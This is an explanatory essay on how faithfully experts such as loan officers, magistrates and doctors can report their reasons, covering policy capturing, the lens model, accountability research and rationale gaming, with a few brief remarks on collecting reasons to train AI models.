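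Ericsson and Simon had predicted this, but Ericsson was testing his own theory, and an average close to zero can hide tasks on which talking helps or hurts. Some experiments have found that talking hurts performance when people have to recognise faces or solve problems that need a sudden insight. A radiologist might have similar trouble talking through an X-ray. Choi and Arguello, in *The Effects of Thinking Aloud on Participants during Search and Sensemaking*, also warn that thinking aloud can influence people who are researching a complex topic.

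*Tell Us What You Really Think* (2023) found no such disruption in two studies with 201 people. The participants took a test made up of questions with a tempting wrong answer. A typical question of this kind asks what place a runner is in after overtaking the person in second. Psychologists usually assume that people who answer correctly have stopped to reflect and that people who give the tempting answer have not. The transcripts showed that this was mostly true, but they also showed that some people were right without reflecting and others reflected and were still wrong, which the answers alone could not have revealed.

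A bank that requires its officers to explain each loan as they assess it may make better loans. But the explanations will then describe more careful decisions than the officers normally make, which is a problem for a developer who wants to predict their normal decisions.

Explaining can also make choices worse. Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler reported in 1991 that students who analysed their reasons for liking different strawberry jams agreed much less with expert tasters than students who only rated the jams. The first group probably concentrated on qualities that were easy to put into words. Explaining may prompt people to check their steps when a problem has a correct answer, but judgements of taste have few steps to check. Many professional judgements, such as whether a borrower seems trustworthy, involve both checkable steps and taste.

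### Why practice hides the steps

A trainee officer who reads a bakery's bank statements has to add up the deposits, compare them with last year's and remember to leave out the insurer's payment. She could say each step aloud. After several thousand files, she glances at a page and sees that the business is recovering. Ericsson and Simon compare this change to compiling a computer program, which makes it run much faster but hides the intermediate results. The practised officer no longer holds the steps in working memory, so she can't report them.

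*Tacit knowledge* is knowledge that people can use but cannot put into words. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". Some tacit knowledge was once explicit, like the officer's sums, but some never was. Wilson and Dunn, in *Self-Knowledge*, include perception and the learning of physical skills among the mental processes that are closed to introspection. The experts whose reasoning is most worth recording may therefore be among the least able to report it.

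In a 2014 study, Maura Sullivan and colleagues recorded three surgeons teaching an emergency procedure for opening a patient's airway, then compared the lessons with a full list of steps compiled from interviews with surgeons. The three surgeons left out about half of the actions and nearly three-quarters of the decisions. They could describe many more of the steps when an interviewer prompted them, so they did not seem to be withholding anything. The sample was tiny, and the list may also have missed steps that none of the surgeons interviewed could put into words.

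The builders of *expert systems* ran into the same difficulty in the 1970s and 1980s. These programs decided questions such as which infection a patient had by applying hundreds of if-then rules. Programmers interviewed specialists for months to get the rules. Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of the field, called this stage the *knowledge acquisition bottleneck* because it was slower and harder than writing the software. Specialists could easily recite textbook rules, but programs built on those rules failed on cases the specialists found simple.

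Paul Johnson, who studied expertise in that period, described a professor of medicine who taught students one way to diagnose patients and used another himself. When Johnson pointed this out, the professor replied that he did not know how he made diagnoses. He had to teach something, so he came up with plausible methods and hoped students could turn them into effective ones. A developer who recorded the professor's lectures would have collected plausible reasons that had little to do with his own decisions as a physician.

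### Interviewing an expert about one case

Researchers responded with *cognitive task analysis*, a family of methods for finding out what experts notice, know and decide as they work. One of the most widely used is the *critical decision method*, which Gary Klein and colleagues developed in the 1980s by interviewing fire commanders. The interviewer doesn't ask how the expert usually works. Instead, the interview goes over a single difficult case several times:

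1. The expert chooses a case in which her own judgement made a difference.
2. She tells the story from start to finish without interruption, and the interviewer repeats it back so that she can correct it.
3. Together they draw a timeline and mark each point at which she could have acted differently.
4. At each of these points, the interviewer asks what she saw and heard, what she expected to happen, what she wanted to achieve and which other options she considered.
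5. The interviewer asks what would have happened if a fact had been different, and what a beginner would have missed.

In a case that Klein made famous, a lieutenant took his crew into a house to put out what looked like a kitchen fire, felt that something was wrong and ordered everyone out. The floor then collapsed, because the real fire was in the basement. The lieutenant attributed his decision to extrasensory perception. When interviewed, he recalled that the room had been too hot and too quiet for a small fire and that water had not had its usual effect. These clues would be far more useful to a trainee than his first explanation. But by then he knew about the basement, so hindsight may have helped him choose them.

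Hepenstal, Zhang and colleagues, in *An analysis of expertise in intelligence analysis*, used the method with six defence intelligence analysts, each of whom described one memorable task. The interviews showed that the analysts relied heavily on a sense of what was normal, built up by reading many routine reports, to spot unusual events. Hepenstal and colleagues warn that new analysts might not acquire that sense if software read the reports for them. Each analyst checked a diagram of their own account, which would catch the interviewer's misunderstandings but not anything false that the analyst sincerely believed.

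Some experimental evidence suggests that careful interviewing helps. Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, repeated the swapped-photograph experiment with 30 students. After some choices, and before the student saw the photograph again, an interviewer spent up to 45 minutes helping the student relive the choice. The interviewer asked how the student had looked at the faces and what happened next, but never asked why. Students detected 80% of the swaps after these interviews, compared with 33% after an ordinary request for reasons.

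The difference is large, but the interviewer knew which photographs were false, and a student who has spent half an hour recalling a face will naturally recognise it better. Remembering which face one chose is also easier than knowing what made it attractive. The experiment suggests that patient questions about "how" can keep people from explaining a choice they didn't make, but it doesn't show that the reasons they give for their real choices are correct. The interviews also produced about 2,900 words per choice, compared with 208 for the ordinary explanations, so few employers could afford them for more than a small number of decisions.

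The last step of the critical decision method also conflicts with Ericsson and Simon's advice. The interviewer asks the expert to imagine a case that did not happen, and Ericsson and Simon class answers to such questions among the furthest removed from what people actually thought. Yet this may be the most useful step for training a model. If the officer says that she would also have approved the bakery's loan for a new customer, her answer settles which rule applies to loan 6. A bank should probably treat that answer as a prediction and test it on a real file.

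### Reasons as arguments

Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber suggested in 2011 that humans evolved the ability to reason mainly to persuade others and to judge whether to be persuaded. Their *argumentative theory of reasoning* would explain why people readily find reasons for what they already believe and are satisfied with weak ones until somebody objects. It would also explain why the same people are quite good at finding flaws in someone else's argument.

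Emmanuel Trouche, Johansson, Hall and Mercier tested part of the theory in 2016 with a variation on the card trick. People wrote arguments for their answers to logic problems, then judged arguments presented as other participants', one of which was their own. More than half of those who did not recognise their own argument rejected it, and they were more likely to do so when their original answer had been wrong.

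If Mercier and Sperber are right, an officer writing a note about a loan will tend to argue for the loan more than recount how she decided on it. She would then probably leave out doubts and rejected alternatives, as the software architects often did in their documents. Her reasoning could still be sound, and a colleague who challenged it afterwards would probably help her improve it, but the note would not necessarily become a more accurate account of how she decided.

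The theory is about why humans can reason, so it doesn't show that any particular reason is false. When the officer subtracts the insurer's payment from the bakery's sales, she may be reasoning alone to find out something she doesn't know. If a different answer would have led her to refuse the loan, the calculation helped produce her decision, whatever she later writes to persuade her manager.

### Which reasons to trust, and when to ask

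Nisbett and Wilson expect people to be right about an influence when it was easy to notice, seems a likely cause and has few likely alternatives. They expect people to miss the influence of the order in which they saw things, comparisons with the previous case, another person's tone of voice, and things that didn't happen. Together with Ericsson and Simon's account of working memory, this gives a rough guide to what the credit officer could report about a loan.

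| What influenced her | When she could probably report it |
|---|---|
| The bank's cut-off score of 620 | At any time, since it is a written rule |
| Her calculation of sales without the insurer's payment | As she does it, or just afterwards |
| Her impression that the statements look healthy | The impression at the time; some of what caused it in a careful interview |
| Her liking for the owner | Only if she notices it and is willing to say so |
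| The much weaker application she read just before | Probably never |

An expert is therefore most likely to report her reasons faithfully when she works through a decision slowly, in words or numbers, or when a case is unusual enough that she has to stop and think. Her account of a routine approval that takes 20 seconds will reveal very little, and if a form requires a reason, she will mostly restate the bank's policy in her own words.

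A bank could ask its loan officers to think aloud over a few files a month and keep the long interviews for decisions that surprised a colleague, ideally on the same day as the decision. It would have to detect the influence of the previous application another way, such as by checking whether an officer approves more loans after reading a weak application.

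## Checking a stated reason against a run of decisions

A check like that works even if the officer doesn't know what influenced her, because it looks for a pattern across many loans. The same approach can test the reasons she gives. Her note on the bakery fits her decision whether or not the sales figures persuaded her. But if, across 200 loans, she approves businesses with falling sales as often as those with rising sales, sales are probably not her main reason.

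Psychologists call the usual method *policy capturing*. They infer how a person weighs the facts by fitting a statistical model to many of her decisions, then compare those weights with the ones she states.

### Working out an officer's weights

Suppose the officer says that cash flow counts for 60% of her judgement of a small business, collateral (property the bank could seize if the borrower defaults) for 30%, and years of trading for 10%. To check this, the bank asks her to rate 100 applications from 0 to 100 for how willing she would be to lend. An analyst scores each application from 0 to 10 on the three facts, which researchers call *cues*. The analyst then looks for the equation that comes closest to reproducing her ratings. With k cues it has this form:

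y = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

Here y is her rating and each x is an application's score on one cue. Each coefficient b is the number of points her rating rises when that score goes up by one and the others stay the same. The constant b₀ is the rating for an application that scores zero on everything. Suppose the best fit is:

rating = 10 + (1.6 × cash flow) + (2.4 × collateral) + (4.0 × years of trading)

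The three coefficients add up to 8, and dividing each by 8 gives relative weights of 20%, 30% and 50%. This shortcut works only because all three scores use the same scale and vary by similar amounts. If the analyst had entered the age of the business in months, its coefficient would have been much smaller, even though the officer's decisions would have been the same.

The officer believes she gives years of trading the least weight, but they have the most weight in the fitted equation. The cases of two new applicants show the effect of this mismatch.

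| | Café | Hardware shop |
|---|---|---|
| Cash flow | 9 | 4 |
| Collateral | 5 | 5 |
| Years of trading | 2 | 9 |
| Total using her stated weights | 7.1 | 4.8 |
| Total using the fitted weights | 4.3 | 6.8 |

For example, the café's first total is (0.6 × 9) + (0.3 × 5) + (0.1 × 2) = 7.1. A trainee who learned from what the officer says would expect her to prefer the café, while one who learned from her ratings would expect the hardware shop.

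If the fitted weights are right, the officer has described her policy inaccurately, but she may still be a good lender. Older businesses may be safer, in which case her actual policy could be better than the one she describes.

### The lens model

To find out how good her policy is, the bank needs to know what happened to the loans. The psychologist Kenneth Hammond and his colleagues developed a way to include outcomes, building on Egon Brunswik's *lens model*. In this model, the facts in a file are like a lens through which the officer tries to see something she can't observe directly, which is how much the borrower will repay. The analyst fits one equation to her ratings and another, using the same cues, to the repayments. The *lens model equation* connects the two:

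rₐ = G·Rₑ·Rₛ + C·√(1 − Rₑ²)·√(1 − Rₛ²)

- rₐ, called *achievement*, is the correlation between her ratings and the repayments.
- Rₑ measures how well a weighted sum of the cues can predict the repayments.
- Rₛ measures how well a weighted sum of the cues can reproduce her ratings. It is lower if she is inconsistent.
- G is the correlation between the predictions of the two equations. It is high if she weighs the cues in much the way that best predicts repayment.
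- C is the correlation between what the two equations leave unexplained.

If Rₑ is 0.8, Rₛ is 0.9, G is 0.7 and C is zero, her achievement is 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 0.50. With ideal weights (G = 1) it would be 0.72. If C were 0.2, it would add about 0.05 to either figure. A positive C may mean that the officer is using something that affects repayment but is missing from the database, such as the bakery's hotel contract. But C can also be high by chance, as Dhami (2001) notes in *Bailing and jailing the fast and frugal way*, a thesis on English magistrates that reviews much of this research.

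The equation doesn't include the officer's stated reasons, so she could score well on every term and still misdescribe her weights. Outcomes are also hard to get. The bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, and nobody can know whether a defendant held in custody would have offended if released. Many studies therefore leave outcomes out and look only at the expert's side of the model.

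### Stockbrokers, investors and magistrates

Slovic (1968), in *Analyzing the Expert Judge*, tried policy capturing on two young stockbrokers. Broker A chose 11 facts he would need to judge a company's shares, such as its prospects for the coming year and the ratio of its share price to its earnings. Slovic combined high and low values of these facts to invent 128 companies, and both brokers rated all of them on a nine-point scale from "strongly recommend not buying" to "strongly recommend buying". Afterwards, each broker divided 100 points among the facts to show how much each fact had counted.

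Broker A's points were very close to the fitted weights, while Broker B's were less accurate. Even Broker A seems to have overestimated how many facts he used. He had given an elaborate rationale for including each of the 11 facts, but only six had a statistically significant effect of their own on his ratings. Four others mattered only in combination with another fact, and the number of shares the company had issued made no detectable difference.

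How accurate the brokers' stated weights appear also depends on how one measures importance. Good prospects raised Broker A's average rating by 2.17 points and a good past year raised it by 0.43, so prospects were about five times as important. Another common measure, the share of the variation in his ratings that each fact accounts for, squares these effects and makes prospects about 26 times as important. By that measure, neither broker's stated weights were close to the weights calculated from his ratings. Slovic argued that the first measure was better if one believes that experts should have some insight into their own weights, but this argument assumes part of what the comparison was supposed to test.

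Some of Broker A's judgements would not fit into any list of weights. He liked a high volume of trading in a share whose price was rising but not in one whose price was falling. When Slovic showed him charts of three such patterns, he had a sensible explanation for each. He may have been right, but he gave these explanations after seeing the charts. He could have been making sense of the patterns afterwards, as people in the card-trick experiments did when they explained why they had chosen photographs they had not in fact chosen.

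Two brokers are too few to show how well experts in general know their own weights. Slovic, Fleissner and Bauman described their experiment in *Analyzing the Use of Information in Investment Decision Making* as an illustration of the method, not a finished investigation, and it is sensible to read the 1968 study the same way.

Venture capitalists, who invest in young companies, seem to be worse at describing their decisions. Most earlier researchers had asked them afterwards how they chose. Zacharakis and Meyer (1998), in *A lack of insight*, used policy capturing instead and concluded that these investors did not understand their own decisions well. According to Dhami, some of these investors judged repeated cases consistently, with correlations above 0.80, so at least some had a stable policy that they could have described.

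Dhami's own study was about bail. When an English court adjourns a case, magistrates decide whether the defendant goes free, goes free with conditions or waits in custody. Dhami gave 81 magistrates 27 invented cases to analyse, along with some repeats and others for testing the results. Each case contained nine facts, including the seriousness of the offence, the defendant's gender and the prosecution's request. The magistrates then ranked the nine facts by importance.

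The model that fitted best on average, which Dhami called the *Matching Heuristic*, is much simpler than a weighted sum. It checks a few facts in a fixed order and predicts conditions or custody as soon as one fact favours either. For 61 of the magistrates, the best version used just one fact. Only 13 of those 61 had ranked that fact first, compared with about seven expected from random rankings. Across all nine facts and all the magistrates, the average correlation between the stated and fitted rankings was 0.09. Magistrates tended to give higher ranks than the model did to facts mentioned in the bail law, and lower ranks to facts such as gender.

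This evidence is weaker than it looks because the fitted policies were not very accurate. On cases that Dhami had kept back for testing, the Matching Heuristic correctly predicted about 65% of the lay magistrates' decisions, compared with roughly half for guessing. A rule that gave all nine facts equal weight predicted 63%. Since a model that mostly uses one fact did hardly better than one that uses all nine, it is hard to be confident about which facts a magistrate relied on.

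A second study, Dhami's analysis of real hearings in two courts, is more convincing. A model using only three facts reproduced about 95% of the decisions it was fitted to and remained fairly accurate on new cases. Most of those facts were earlier decisions or requests by the police, the prosecution or previous magistrates, which the magistrates tended not to name as important. *Psychological Models of Professional Decision Making*, a related 2003 article in *Psychological Science*, described the courts as "passing the buck".

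*On getting inside the judge's mind* says that people might dismiss such research because it did not study real cases or because it pooled the decisions of many judges. Each of Dhami's two studies is open to one of these objections, since the first used invented cases and the second could not separate the magistrates who sat together.

In another study that Dhami reviews, nine judges in Ohio decided whether pregnant teenagers in 48 invented cases were mature. The judges reported giving all six facts in each case equal weight, but the fitted models showed them using between two and four. Policy capturing studies commonly find that people say they consider more facts, and weigh them more evenly, than their decisions suggest.

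### How an honest expert can look mistaken

Some of the gap between stated and fitted weights may come from the method. The loan officer's stated weights are 60% for cash flow and 10% for years of trading, while the fitted weights are 20% and 50%. Both pairs add up to 70%, so if each business's two scores were equal, both sets of weights would produce the same ratings, and no amount of data could show which set she used.

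Real cues are seldom that closely related, but weaker correlations also make the two sets of weights harder to tell apart. If the three cues varied equally and were unrelated, the totals from the two sets of weights would correlate at 0.62. If every pair of cues correlated at 0.5, the totals would correlate at 0.89. The fitted weights would then depend heavily on a few unusual businesses, like the café.

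The bail research has this problem too. In Dhami's courtroom data, police decisions were substantially correlated with defendants' previous convictions and bail records. A magistrate who weighed previous convictions could therefore appear to be following the police. But the 2003 article reports that the earlier decisions were not significantly related to case characteristics, which would make this explanation less likely.

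Researchers can avoid correlated cues by inventing cases in which the facts vary independently, as Slovic did. But experts may find the invented cases strange and judge them differently from real ones. Only about a third of the 143 policy-capturing studies that Dhami and colleagues reviewed had used real cases.

An equation with many cues can also fit chance patterns in a small sample. Slovic had almost 12 companies for each fact. Dhami had only three cases for each fact, too few for a standard regression, and therefore used simpler models. Testing the equation on new cases helps, but even an equation that predicts well may have the wrong weights. Robyn Dawes and Bernard Corrigan showed in 1974 that equal weights often predict outcomes about as well as carefully fitted ones.

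The expert may also be using facts that the analyst doesn't have. Suppose the bank's database contains only last quarter's cash flow, but the officer reads two years of statements and looks for steady income. If older businesses have steadier incomes, the equation will give years of trading some of the weight that belongs to cash flow. The analyst would then wrongly conclude that she was mistaken about her reasons.

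She and the analyst may also mean different things by "important". If a branch manager turns away businesses with poor cash flow before she sees them, cash flow will hardly vary among her applications and will explain little of the difference between her ratings. She could still truthfully say it matters most, because she would refuse any business with poor cash flow.

### Recognising one's own policy

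Dividing 100 points among several facts is an unnatural task, and people may know more about their decisions than they can express this way. Reilly and Doherty (1992), in *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies*, tested this by asking people to pick their own policy from a set of policies described by their weights. According to Dhami, people were quite successful.

This is good evidence that people have some insight into how they decide. But recognising a policy is much easier than stating one. The loan officer might pick out hers because she remembers caring more than her colleagues do about how long a business has traded. A company that collects written reasons is asking people to state how they decide, which they do badly. It could show each officer several sets of weights and ask which is hers, but only after fitting the weights to the officers' past decisions.

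In a similar test, reported in *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions*, 32 British family doctors tried to identify their own prescribing policies among those of other doctors. They were no better at identifying the policies they had stated than the ones researchers had fitted to their decisions. The stated policies might have been easier to recognise if they had captured how the doctors saw themselves.

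People may also state their weights more accurately when they have fewer facts to weigh. Dhami describes a 1975 experiment by Cook and Stewart that compared seven ways of asking people for their weights. All seven worked about equally well, and the stated weights predicted people's judgements fairly well, especially when there were three facts rather than seven.

Some experts may know their reasons but prefer not to state them. A magistrate who knows she relies on the defendant's gender has a good motive not to say so. Dhami treats the magistrates' rankings as what they were willing and able to say publicly, not as a measure of their insight. The pessimistic reading therefore overstates the problem, because not every gap between stated reasons and decisions is a failure of self-knowledge. Some experts can state their weights fairly well, as Broker A did, and others might do better with fewer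 facts to weigh and more freedom to be frank. But a bank should test an officer's exact percentages before relying on them, and it should be especially wary of a long list of things she says she considered.

### Two simpler checks

A bank can also check an officer's reasons with a *prediction test*, which doesn't require fitting an equation. One colleague reads her rationales for past loans and then predicts her decisions on new applications. Another colleague predicts the same decisions without having seen the rationales. If the first colleague is no more accurate than the second, the rationales haven't improved on what any lender would have guessed. This test applies Nisbett and Wilson's comparison with a stranger to future decisions.

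For this test the bank needs rationales that the officer wrote before the new decisions, and enough decisions to rule out luck. If the colleague with the rationales predicts 35 out of 40 correctly and the other predicts 30, the difference could easily be due to chance. If they predict 175 and 150 out of 200, chance is an unlikely explanation. The bank could reach 200 by combining 40 decisions from each of five officers, but it would then learn about their rationales only as a group. It should also choose applications on which lenders tend to disagree, because a colleague can predict the easy ones without the rationales.

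Some evidence suggests people can do this. Dhami describes experiments from the 1960s in which Hammond and colleagues had pairs of people work on the same problems and then predict each other's judgements. They did this quite well. But they had seen each other's judgements, so they had more to learn from than written reasons.

A rationale can pass the prediction test without being faithful. If the officer favors owners she likes but cites recovered sales in her notes, the notes will still predict her decisions well as long as she likes most of the owners whose sales have recovered. They will fail when an owner she dislikes applies with excellent sales.

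A *removal test* comes closer to checking faithfulness. The officer wrote that she approved the bakery's loan because a flood had caused the missed payments, so the bank shows her the same file without the flood. If she still approves the loan, the flood probably did not decide the matter. The bank needs the original file, her stated reason and an altered copy, and it has to disguise the copy and wait some weeks because she may remember the bakery. The test is easier to run on an AI model, which can start afresh with each file. Giving the two versions to different officers would avoid the memory problem but show what influences officers on average, not what influenced her.

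Deleting the flood might mislead the bank, because people react to missing information in different ways. When the last fact that Dhami's model checked was missing, one of the two courts tended to release defendants unconditionally, while the other tended to impose conditions or custody. Replacing the flood with a different cause, such as overspending, would be better.

Some decisions change even when the facts stay the same. Dhami's magistrates saw seven of their cases twice, and only 29 of the 81 repeated their original decision in all seven. The bank should therefore include some unaltered copies, to see how often the officer changes her mind anyway. If the flood was one of two reasons that were each sufficient alone, removing it would not change her decision, even if it had influenced her. Asking her for a rating out of 100 instead of a yes or no might reveal a smaller effect, and a copy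 with both reasons removed could show whether they mattered together.

A bank could combine these checks using fairly little staff time. Slovic's brokers took between four and five minutes per company, so an officer could rate 40 invented applications in about three hours. If each application contained three facts, the bank would have slightly more cases per fact than Slovic had. The officer would write a one-line reason for ten of her ratings. A month later, she would rate disguised copies of those ten applications, with the fact she gave as her reason changed, along with unaltered copies of ten others. Her colleagues could use her earlier loan notes to predict her ratings. The bank should wait until the end to ask what percentage weight she gives each fact, because an officer who has just said that cash flow counts for 60% may rate the applications to match.

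## How people change their reasons when someone will judge them

A loan officer who knows that the bank will test her notes may change what she writes. Suppose the bank announces that a committee will read her reasons whenever she overrides the software. She might look at the bakery's file again and refuse the loan. She might still approve it, but write about sales because she knows the committee likes sales figures. Or she might approve it and leave out her worry about the hotel so that nobody can criticise it.

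If a loan officer changes her decision because she expects to be judged, the bank may get better loans, and her notes may still give her real reasons. If she changes only her stated reason, the notes will be more convincing but reveal less about how she lends. If she leaves out a doubt, her record will look the same as that of an officer who had none.

### Doctors who had to justify antibiotics

The best evidence that asking for a reason can change a decision comes from a 2016 trial by Daniella Meeker and colleagues. Doctors often prescribe antibiotics for colds, flu and acute bronchitis, although viruses cause nearly all cases and antibiotics don't work on viruses. The trial involved 248 clinicians at 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles. All of them received training on the prescribing guidelines, and the researchers then randomly assigned each practice up to three further measures for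 18 months.

*Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing* (Persell, Doctor and colleagues, 2016) describes a pilot trial of one such measure, *accountable justification*. When a clinician ordered an antibiotic for one of these illnesses, the software prompted the clinician to type a reason and displayed a warning that colleagues could see it in the patient's record. If the clinician typed nothing, the record would state that no justification was given. Clinicians who cancelled the order did not have to give a reason.

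Clinicians did not have to give reasons under the other two measures. *Peer comparison* was a regular email telling clinicians whether they were among the "top performers", who prescribed the fewest unnecessary antibiotics. *Suggested alternatives* was a list of other treatments that appeared on the screen. The table shows how often clinicians prescribed antibiotics for illnesses that did not warrant them.

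| Measure | At the start | After 18 months | Extra fall compared with the control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (control group) | 24.1% | 13.1% | |
| Accountable justification | 23.2% | 5.2% | 7.0 points |
| Peer comparison | 19.9% | 3.7% | 5.2 points |
| Suggested alternatives | 22.1% | 6.1% | 5.0 points (could be chance) |

Unsuitable prescribing fell by 18 percentage points where clinicians had to justify themselves and by 11 points where they didn't. The justifications therefore account for about seven points of the drop, with a plausible range of three to nine.

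The pilot trial suggests that being watched can have a large effect even when nobody asks for a reason. Half of the 28 clinicians in the trial, all at one Chicago clinic, had to justify prescribing antibiotics. Their prescribing rate fell from 22.2% to 4.7%, while the rate among the other half fell from 29.4% to 5.9%. Among ten doctors at the clinic who were not in the trial, it fell only from 35.3% to 28.6%. Persell and colleagues think the participants prescribed less mainly because they knew that researchers were monitoring them. Doctors who volunteer for such a trial may also be more willing to change. The pilot was too small to rule out a useful effect from the justifications.

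CIDRAP's *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship* covers the year after the main trial ended. Among clinicians who were no longer prompted to justify themselves, unsuitable prescribing rose from 6.1% to 10.2%, while in the control group it fell from 14.2% to 11.8%. The difference between the two groups was no longer statistically significant. Among clinicians who had received the emails, the rate rose from 4.8% to 6.3%, still significantly lower than in the control group. The researchers suggested that clinicians would quickly notice when a prompt disappeared, whereas the emails may have made careful prescribing part of their self-image.

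Other methods of changing prescribing can also lose their effect. *Antibiotic Prescribing Patterns for Respiratory Tract Illnesses* followed 29 practices that had received teaching and feedback but had not been asked to give reasons. Their antibiotic prescribing rate for these illnesses fell from 35.2% to 23.0% during the programme, then rose to 28.9% in the 14 months after the feedback stopped.

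The justification prompt seems to have changed what doctors did while it was on their screens more than what they believed about antibiotics. That is still worthwhile for patients, but it limits which reasons a developer can collect. At the rates in the table, doctors treating 1,000 such patients would have written 232 antibiotic prescriptions at the start of the trial and 52 at the end. A developer could collect the reasons for those 52. But doctors who considered an antibiotic and decided against it left no explanation, and their reasons would probably be the most useful for a model to learn.

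### What clinicians typed in the box

Brown, Zelch and colleagues (2022), in *A Qualitative Description of Clinician Free-Text Rationales Entered within Accountable Justification Interventions*, studied 560 reasons that 50 clinicians in Chicago gave in response to similar prompts for orders other than antibiotics. The prompts appeared when a clinician ordered opioids, risky drugs for older patients, or tests that older patients probably did not need.

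Clinicians typed a reason about two-thirds of the time and otherwise allowed a note in the record that they had given none. They explained 76% of the opioid orders but only 21% of the tests. The reasons averaged 29 characters, the length of one clinician's "pain not responsive to nsaids" (NSAIDs are a group of painkillers that includes ibuprofen).

Three physicians then judged whether each reason would justify the order. They rated 65% of the reasons as uncertain and about 6% as inappropriate. The uncertain ratings don't mean that the decisions were bad, because the physicians saw nothing else from the patient's record and most of these reasons were too short to judge without it.

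Some of the ratings show how a clinician might learn to write reasons that get higher ratings. One clinician justified a prostate cancer test for an elderly man with "Pt insistence", meaning the patient insisted. The physicians rated this inappropriate, and medically it probably was. But it is one of the most believable reasons in the collection, because it makes the clinician look weak. Another clinician wrote "benefits outweigh the risks, patient understands the risks", which the physicians rated appropriate. They were uncertain about a note that named the risks the patient had accepted, sedation and falls, but did not say the benefits outweighed them.

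Brown and colleagues suggest that hospitals could use such reasons to measure individual clinicians' performance. If a hospital did that, the clinician who wrote "Pt insistence" would soon learn that the stock phrase scores better. Their other suggestion, which seems safer, is that hospitals could change the software so that a prompt no longer appears in cases where clinicians keep giving the same good reason for overriding it. Honest answers would then lead to fewer interruptions.

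### When having to explain makes people think harder

Psychologists use *accountability* to mean the expectation of having to justify oneself to others. Philip Tetlock, who has studied it since the 1980s, thinks its effects depend on what people know about their audience and whether they have already committed to a position.

Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, asked 325 people for their views on four political issues, including capital punishment. They told some participants that their answers would be anonymous, and told the others that they would have to justify their views in a recorded conversation with another participant, who was liberal, conservative or of unknown opinions. Half the participants wrote down their thoughts before stating their position, and half afterwards.

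The researchers also scored how complex the written thoughts were. Someone who wrote only that capital punishment was barbaric got a 1, while someone torn between the horror of some crimes and the risk of executing an innocent person got a 3.

The results supported Tetlock's three predictions. People who knew what their audience thought moved their stated views towards the audience's. People who did not know, and had not yet taken a position, thought in more complex ways, as if they were preparing for objections from any side. Tetlock calls this *preemptive self-criticism*. But people who had already taken a position mostly looked for reasons they were right, which he calls *defensive bolstering*.

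In an interview with Government Executive (2017), Tetlock compared some of the shifts towards an audience to an elastic band, because people snap back when the audience leaves. He said that bolstering makes people more extreme and more rigid. Tetlock and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which decision-makers had to answer to a sceptical board about a failing policy. Those with the least secure jobs were the most likely to put more money into the policy. An officer who has to defend the bakery's loan after two missed payments might likewise recommend lending more.

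In a 1999 review of this research, Jennifer Lerner and Tetlock concluded that accountability is most likely to improve thinking if people learn about it before they form an opinion. It also helps if the audience's views are unknown and the audience is well informed, wants accuracy, cares more about how people reached their decision than what they decided, and has a legitimate reason to ask. Few workplaces meet all of these conditions. The loan officer, for example, would soon learn which reasons the committee prefers, so the audience's views would no longer be unknown.

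The overall evidence is more encouraging than the experiments on bolstering. *Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability*, a review of 266 experiments, describes many desirable effects of accountability on people's decisions and behaviour. But most of this research studied students in laboratories, so it may not apply to experienced staff with careers to protect.

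Experiments with professionals have had mixed results. In one reported by Accountable Governance, a research project at Utrecht University, accountability seemed to help regulators recall information accurately and avoid giving too much weight to whatever they had read last. *Do the Right Thing* describes a simulated meeting in which accountability sometimes led staff from several advertising agencies to emphasise information acceptable to the people they answered to, even when it was not the most accurate.

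This makes it hard for a bank to decide when to tell an officer that it wants her reasons. Telling her beforehand may improve the loan decision, but her note will then be a poor guide to how she usually lends. If the bank asks only after she has decided, she will be more inclined to defend her decision, though a promise not to reopen the loan might help.

The bank also has to decide whether to judge her on her reasoning or her results. Tetlock and Mellers, in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, discuss the same choice for intelligence analysts. American standards from 2007 mostly concern how analysts reason. Analysts should, for example, separate evidence from assumptions and consider alternative explanations where appropriate. Critics worry that such standards become a ritual, and that analysts put their effort into appearing rigorous. Judging people on results can also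 backfire. Managers at the food company Heinz got bonuses only if earnings rose each year, so they changed the timing of shipments to make sure earnings rose.

Tetlock and Mellers argue that judging people on both their reasoning and their results may protect against the worst effects of judging either alone. The committee could read the officer's notes alongside the repayment records for her loans, so that she could not succeed by writing good notes about bad loans. She might still find it easiest to look good on both measures by refusing any bakery that has had a flood.

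### Choosing a reason that will pass

*Rationale gaming* means choosing or wording a rationale to pass a check, regardless of what led to the decision. It doesn't require a false statement. Suppose the officer favours people who went to her old school, and a schoolmate's business is competing with another for the last of the branch's lending budget. She writes that cash flow matters most or that collateral does, depending on which favours her schoolmate's business. Either reason would satisfy the committee, which would have to compare many of her notes to see that she changes her criteria to suit the applicant.

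Norton, Vandello and Darley (2004), in *Casuistry and Social Category Bias*, found this pattern in six studies of choices between job candidates or college applicants. Participants whose choices were biased by gender or race justified them by exaggerating the value of whatever qualifications their preferred candidate had. Norton and colleagues argue that this lets people appear unbiased to themselves as well as to others. The officer might sincerely believe each of her notes, in which case asking her to be more honest would not change them.

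Barron, Ditlmann and colleagues (2024), in *Explicit and Implicit Belief-Based Gender Discrimination*, looked for people who discriminate only when they have an excuse. They gave 80 people several quizzes and awarded certificates to the top scorers in general knowledge and in a word search. Another 240 people then played employers. In each of several rounds, the employers chose between two quiz-takers, knowing only their gender and certificates, and earned money if they picked the one who had done better on a separate logic test. Women had not done worse than men on that test.

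When a man and a woman had the same certificates, employers chose the man 57% of the time. When each had a different certificate, they chose the man about 58% of the time. The excuse of different certificates seemed to make no difference on average, but some individual employers did change their choices. They favoured women when the candidates were equally qualified, where a preference for men would have been obvious, and favoured men when the certificates differed. Barron and colleagues estimate that 4% to 8% of all employers discriminated against women only when the difference in certificates could hide it.

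That is only about 10 to 19 people, playing a game for small sums, and the researchers measured their choices, not written reasons. But the method could help a bank that suspects gaming. The bank could show an officer two invented businesses, swap their strengths while keeping the owners the same, and see whether she still prefers the same owner.

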